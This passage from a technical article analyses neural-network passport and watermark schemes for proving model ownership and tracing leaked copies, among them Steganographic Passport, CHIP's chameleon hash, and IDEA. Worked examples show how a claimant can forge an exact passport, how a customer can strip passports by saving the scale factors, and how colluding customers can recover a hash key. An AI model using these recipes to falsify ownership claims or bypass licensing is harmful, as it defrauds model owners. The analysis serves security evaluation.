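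The owner has to file before anyone else can, because an employee with access to the unreleased model and its passport could file under his own name. The judge also has to trust whoever keeps the record. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that most published schemes don't explicitly require a time-stamp, and they knew of no existing model that had one.

Dates also don't stop someone from preparing a false claim in advance, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed with trigger sets. A dishonest accuser trains a few models of his own and alters 100 images until all the models give the wrong answers for them. He files the images and waits for someone else to release a model for the same task. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so the new model may also fail on these images, making it look as if the accuser had trained it.

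In their tests, the accuser's and the victim's models had different structures and training data. Under the scheme by Adi and colleagues, the victim's model gave the expected wrong answer for 94.3% of the images on CIFAR-10, against a realistic threshold of 29% for a claim. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service gave the expected wrong answer for 68.4%, against a threshold of 42.4%. Altering the CIFAR-10 images took about 14 minutes, plus 18 minutes to train each of ten helper models. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods, which identify a model by its natural behavior instead of an embedded mark.

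Passports should resist this kind of claim. Two separately trained models may make similar mistakes, but their kernels differ, so a passport filed in advance would match only about half the signs of someone else's model. The accuser can't adjust the passport after filing it, so the probability bound is much more convincing here than against a thief who can keep trying.

An exception arises when many people fine-tune the same public model. With the 2019 design, an accuser could solve for a passport that extracts his name from the public kernels, file it, and claim to own every model derived from them. The public model's release date would expose him only if the judge knew where the kernels came from. Trapdoor Normalization prevents this even if the judge doesn't know their origin, because the accuser can't alter the copies that other people have already downloaded and can't find a passport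 that hashes to the signs of the unaltered kernels.

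## One passport per user: licensing and tracing (2024–2026)

A hashed passport filed before release can help show who owns a model. An owner who sells copies to many customers also wants to know which customer leaked a copy, and to stop people without a licence from running the model. Scheme V1 of 2019 tied use of the model to a passport, but every customer received the same one. Trapdoor Normalization, by Liu and colleagues, computes the signature from the passport, and the kernels have to match that signature, so giving each customer a different passport would mean training a separate model for each. From 2024, researchers in Singapore published two designs that need only one full training run for any number of customers.

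### An identity hidden in a photograph

*Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) hides each customer's identity inside a copy of the owner's passport. The owner picks ordinary photographs as the passport, hashes the one for the scale factors with SHA-512, and trains the model until its signature matches the hash. When someone buys a licence, a separate network hides an identity picture in the photographs. The customer receives these altered photographs, which look like the originals, and a model that runs without them.

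The hiding network is invertible, so each of its steps can be run backwards. The supplement to *Steganographic Passport* describes eight blocks that work on two pictures, the photograph and the identity picture. Each block adds to the photograph something it computes from the identity picture, then rescales and shifts the identity picture by amounts it computes from the new photograph. Anyone with both results could undo the blocks in reverse order and recover both pictures exactly. The owner keeps the altered photograph and discards the other result. To read the identity later, the owner runs the network backwards with a secret key picture in place of the discarded result. The network is trained to recover the identity this way.

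Cui and colleagues measured how well this works by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as two pictures become more alike. With the right key, the recovered identity picture scored 41.47, meaning a typical pixel was off by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. With random noise as the key, the average was 15.68, and the picture was unrecognizable. With other pictures from the collection that supplied the key, the average was 35.89, an error of about 4 on the same scale. Anyone who has the hiding network can therefore see a customer's identity by using almost any picture of that kind as the key.

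A licence is valid if the customer's photograph scores above 39 against the owner's and the recovered identity scores above 41 against the one on record. The second threshold is just below the one good result that Cui and colleagues report. They also let an attacker adjust a genuine customer passport for 1,000 steps to make it reveal the attacker's own identity picture. As the identity became clearer, the photograph became less similar to the owner's, and the attacker never met both thresholds.

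A customer can't use the altered photograph to claim ownership, because its hash doesn't match the model's signature.

### Signs that the claimant can choose

To test an ownership claim, the judge inserts the owner's passport and checks that accuracy with and without it differs by at most 0.05 points, that accuracy exceeds a minimum set for the task, and that the signature matches the hash. The match must be perfect before release and at least 93% afterwards.

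To meet the first condition, Cui and colleagues changed the formula for the verification branch to

γ_p(γ_t x̃ + β_t) + β_p

where x̃ is the standardized value, γ_p and β_p come from the passport, and γ_t and β_t are extra factors that the owner trains and keeps. Multiplied out, this is an ordinary scale factor γ_pγ_t and an ordinary bias γ_pβ_t + β_p. A "balance loss" pushes them towards the factors in the customer's model, so the two branches compute nearly the same thing. In the 2024 tests, their average accuracies differed by 0.00 points on ResNet-18 and 0.01 on AlexNet. Deployment accuracy averaged 71.73% on ResNet-18 and 67.50% on AlexNet, compared with 73.60% and 67.66% for unprotected networks.

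*CHIP* reran the method in 2025 with the official code and found a larger gap. AlexNet averaged 67.70% without the passport and 66.15% with it. Most of those owners would fail the 0.05-point test.

Cui and colleagues tested the design against the 2023 attack, giving the forger both branches and 10% of the training data. On AlexNet, the forged passports scored 16.11% on CIFAR-10 and 1.02% on CIFAR-100. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the forged passport matched the forger's own hash perfectly and scored 92.87%, two points below the genuine passport, so only the strict 0.05-point test would have detected the forgery.

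The formula also allows an exact forgery that needs no search. The judge reads each signature bit from the sign of the passport's average multiplied by γ_p, and γ_p comes from a small learned network that the claimant supplies. Suppose a channel in the stolen model has a scale factor of 0.8 and a bias of 0.1. The forger's picture gives an average of 0.34, but its hash calls for a negative sign. He builds the small network so that γ_p = −1 and β_p = 0, then sets γ_t = −0.8 and β_t = −0.1. The product 0.34 × (−1) has the right sign, and the channel computes

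−1 × (−0.8x̃ − 0.1) + 0 = 0.8x̃ + 0.1

exactly as before. Repeating this for every channel gives a perfect signature match and no difference in accuracy, without data and without touching the kernels. Trapdoor Normalization at least forced a thief to change the weights. Cui and colleagues do require the owner to disclose the passing results before release, so a judge who goes by dates could still reject the later claim.

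### Control on a server and on a customer's computer

When the model runs on the owner's server, the customer uploads the passport with each request. The server recovers the identity from the passport and rejects the request if that identity isn't on the list. This works because the owner's program controls access. The passport serves much like a password and plays no part in classifying the image.

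No such program controls access on a customer's own computer. The customer has an ordinary network with its scale factors stored inside, so it runs with or without a passport. *CHIP* criticizes the 2024 design for this. Tracing fails for the same reason. All customers receive identical weights, so a copy found without its passport could have come from any of them.

### A hash with a secret back door

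*CHIP*, by Xu, Cui and Chang, describes a design of the same name that gives each customer a model that needs its own passport. The design uses a chameleon hash, which *Bringing Order to Chaos*, by Derler, Samelin and Slamanig, credits to Krawczyk and Rabin. A chameleon hash works like an ordinary hash, for which nobody can find two inputs that give the same output, except that the holder of a secret key can do so easily.

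A common form takes a message m and an extra number r and computes

hash = g^m × h^r mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Take p = 23, g = 4 and the secret key 3. The public number h is then 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. For message 5 with r = 1, 4⁵ leaves 12, and 12 × 18 = 216 leaves 9. For message 2 with r = 2, 16 × 324 = 5,184 also leaves 9.

Since 4³ leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, the hash equals 4 to the power m + 3r, modulo 23. Powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so two pairs (m, r) collide whenever their values of m + 3r leave the same remainder after division by 11. The pairs (5, 1) and (2, 2) collide because both give 8. Anyone who knows the exponent 3 can find an r that makes any other message collide with them. For message 7, r = 4 gives 19, which also leaves a remainder of 8. Without the exponent, they would first have to work out which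 power of 4 leaves 18. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which is trivial for 23 but infeasible for suitably chosen numbers hundreds of digits long.

In CHIP, the message is the SHA-512 hash of the passport for the scale factors, and r is a certificate. The owner's certificate is a copyright text, such as "Copyright to Alice", converted to a number. The bits of the result form the signature. For example, a result of 9 is 01001 in binary, so five channels would have the signs −, +, −, −, +.

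### Making a customer's copy

The owner trains one master model with this signature and keeps it private. For each customer, the owner then takes three steps:

1. Copy the owner's passport and the small learned network that turns passport averages into factors. Adjust both so that the new passport differs from the owner's and from every earlier customer's, while the signs stay the same and the factors stay close to the master model's.
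2. Hash the new passport and use the secret key to compute the certificate that makes the pair collide with the owner's.
3. Give the customer the adjusted model, the passport and the certificate.

The first step repurposes the oracle-passport attack for the owner's use. It needs no training images and does not change the kernels. In *CHIP*'s released code, the same script generates customer copies and runs the forgery tests.

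Without a further change, one customer's passport would often work in another's model. All the passports have to produce the same signs, so the small network receives similar averages from each of them and gives similar factors. CHIP therefore adds a skip connection, a path that shrinks the passport to one number per channel and adds it directly to the factor:

γ = Ada(p) + TLP(Avg(W ∗ p))

Here Ada is the shrinking step and TLP is the small network. Suppose customer A's passport contributes 0.9 directly and A's network gives −0.4, for a factor of 0.5. Customer B's passport contributes −0.6 and B's network gives 1.1, also for a factor of 0.5. If B uses her passport in A's model, the factor is about −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0, which inverts the channel.

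*CHIP* tested five customers' copies of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose unprotected version had 95.00% accuracy. Each copy scored close to that with its own passport and below 21% with any other customer's. In a version without the skip connection, one customer's passport scored 92.51% in another customer's model. On a CIFAR-10 AlexNet, 100 completely random passports averaged 10.15%, about the same as guessing.

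### Accuracy and cost

The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four image datasets and both types of normalization. Each pair gives the accuracy without the passport, then with it. All figures come from *CHIP*'s own 2025 runs.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 67.79 | 71.69 |
| Steganographic Passport | 67.70 / 66.15 | 71.68 / 71.60 |
| CHIP, master model | 67.64 / 67.64 | 72.01 / 72.02 |

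CHIP returns to a single set of running averages for both branches, which had ruined networks in 2019. Sharing the averages does no harm here because another balance loss keeps the two branches' factors nearly equal and the channels have the same statistics in both.

*CHIP* also tested networks that classify graphs. Accuracy stayed within half a point of that of the unprotected networks on all four datasets, every signature bit was readable, and copies again worked only with their own passports.

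Training the master model took 3.71 times as long as training an unprotected model for AlexNet, and 3.35 times as long for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, this lengthened a ResNet-18 run on an A100 graphics card from about half an hour to about 106 minutes. Producing five customer copies took only 6.3 to 6.6 minutes for AlexNet and 10.0 to 10.5 minutes for ResNet-18, or about two minutes per ResNet-18 copy. At that rate, copies for a thousand ResNet-18 customers would take about 35 hours. The real figure would be somewhat higher, since each new passport must be sufficiently different from all the earlier ones.

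Running a copy with its passport takes about a third longer than running an unprotected network.

### Keeping the factors and discarding the passport

A customer can avoid both that slowdown and the passport by computing the factors once and storing them in ordinary normalization layers, the same shortcut that defeated V1. The skip connection doesn't prevent this, because CHIP's factors still don't depend on the image being classified.

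*CHIP* doesn't report a test of this shortcut. Its attackers try random passports, forge new ones, retrain the model or prune it, but none saves the factors. The claim that a copy works only for the holder of its passport is therefore true only for customers who don't modify the program.

As with V1, the owner could still prove ownership of such a copy, but tracing the leak is harder. CHIP identifies the leaker by testing each customer's stored passport in the suspect model to see which gives good accuracy. This works on an untouched copy because it still contains the leaker's small network, which the stripped copy lacks. If the owner puts back each customer's network along with that customer's passport, every pair should give good accuracy, since all customers have the same kernels.

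The owner might identify a careless leaker by comparing the saved factors in the leaked model with the exact values in each customer's copy. But the balance loss pushes every customer's factors towards the same targets, so the remaining differences are probably small enough for a little noise or further training to hide.

The shortcut also makes the removal tests harder to interpret. After models were retrained for new datasets, an average of 98.01% of CHIP's signature bits survived on AlexNet and 98.95% on ResNet-18, compared with about 87% on each for Steganographic Passport. But the CHIP models kept their passports in place during retraining, while the rival models trained as ordinary networks. With the passport in place, a change to a kernel that shifts its passport average also changes its scale factor, which may keep the signature stable. A thief who had saved the scale factors would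 also retrain an ordinary network, so the share of CHIP's bits that survived might be closer to the rivals'.

There is less reason to doubt the other removal results. When an attacker fine-tuned CHIP models on 30% of the original data, more than 95% of the bits survived. When the attacker pruned 80% of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, more than 80% of the bits remained readable, but accuracy fell below 20% with batch normalization and below 75% with group normalization.

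### Forging an owner's claim

A claimant under CHIP must pass four tests. The passport must give good accuracy, the signs must match the signature, the chameleon hash of the passport and certificate must match the signs, and the certificate must decode to readable text. The second and third tests allow up to 5% of the bits to be wrong. Licensed customers pass the first three tests, but their certificates look like random numbers, so they fail the fourth.

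*CHIP* also ran the oracle-passport attack on its own models, under the same conditions as for Trapdoor Normalization. The table shows accuracy in percent for AlexNet with batch normalization.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIP, master model with genuine passport | 91.48 | 68.78 | 71.69 | 44.82 |
| CHIP, forged | 82.36 | 48.24 | 64.21 | 32.68 |
| Steganographic Passport, forged | 90.91 | 67.52 | 70.54 | 41.78 |

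The forged passports reproduced every sign in the signature, but their hashes matched only 49% to 53% of the signs. The lower accuracy is a weaker safeguard than the hash because this forger changed only the passport. A claimant who can also adjust the small network can compensate for the skip connection, as the owner does for every customer.

The hash stops a forger only if he cannot choose the public numbers. In the toy system, a forger whose passport hashes to 6 and whose name encodes to 4 could announce g = 4 and h = 2. Then 4⁶ × 2⁴ leaves a remainder of 9, the owner's signature value. With large numbers he can do the same by choosing h and solving for g, which is easy because he knows both exponents. He can also use linear algebra to find a passport with the right signs, so a judge who let claimants supply their own public keys would accept all four of his answers. The owner therefore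 has to put the public key on record before release.

Two customers may also be able to find the secret key. From the toy pairs (5, 1) and (2, 2), anyone can solve 5 + x = 2 + 2x to get the key, x = 3. Each customer has a certificate and can hash the passport, so two customers who share this information have two such pairs. One customer could also get two pairs by buying two licences or by seeing the owner's passport and certificate in court. Cryptographers call this weakness key exposure and have designed chameleon hashes that avoid it. *CHIP* cites the original construction and bases its security on discrete logarithms, but reports no test with colluding customers. If it uses the plain formula, two customers could make a valid certificate for any passport.

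This would matter most on a server, where CHIP issues random passports with matching certificates and approves a request if the pair hashes to the signature. In a test with 100 genuine and 300 forged pairs, the server made no mistakes, but the forgeries were only random guesses. The check can't cancel a licence, because an old pair still hashes to the right value. To do that, the server needs a list of cancelled customers, and with such a list it could use ordinary passwords instead.

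The readable certificate is a better barrier, provided the judge limits its length. In the toy system, r = 2, 13 and 24 all give the same hash, because powers of 18 repeat every 11 steps. A customer can add multiples of the repeat length to a real certificate until its first characters spell his own name, followed by gibberish. This fails if the judge accepts only numbers below the repeat length. Even someone with the secret key would then need to find a passport whose SHA-512 hash has a prescribed value, and nobody knows how to do that.

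### Keys in the input, and work since CHIP

If a key arrives with every image, there are no fixed factors to save. The same group tried this in *IDEA* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a design without passports. They note that an attacker can easily locate passport layers, and they worry about a customer who buys a model once and then sells its predictions online. Their encoder invisibly embeds a key such as "Alice-Bob", naming owner and buyer, in each input picture. The model learns to classify pictures with the right key and to answer at random otherwise. But the customer holds both the encoder and the key, and could bundle them with the model in one program that accepts ordinary pictures. The owner also has to train a separate model for every customer, which the two passport designs avoid.

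*CHIP* first appeared as a preprint on 30 May 2025, and its code page still cited it as a preprint in August 2026. No journal version, independent attack or newer passport design for classifiers seems to have appeared by October 2026.

The closest later work, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025), uses the hash without the passport. It hashes a secret key into a bit string, then uses the string to choose which weights will carry it. The method repeats the string along the list of weights, keeps those that line up with a 1, and filters the remaining weights again in the same way. With 16 weights, an owner's string 1010 and a thief's 0110 each keep eight after one round, four of them shared. After two rounds each keeps four, with none in common, so a thief who embeds his own watermark overwrites few of the weights that carry the owner's. Yao and colleagues tested the method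 on 13 architectures, including transformers. The owner can add a name to the hash, but customers don't have separate keys, so the method can't trace a leak.
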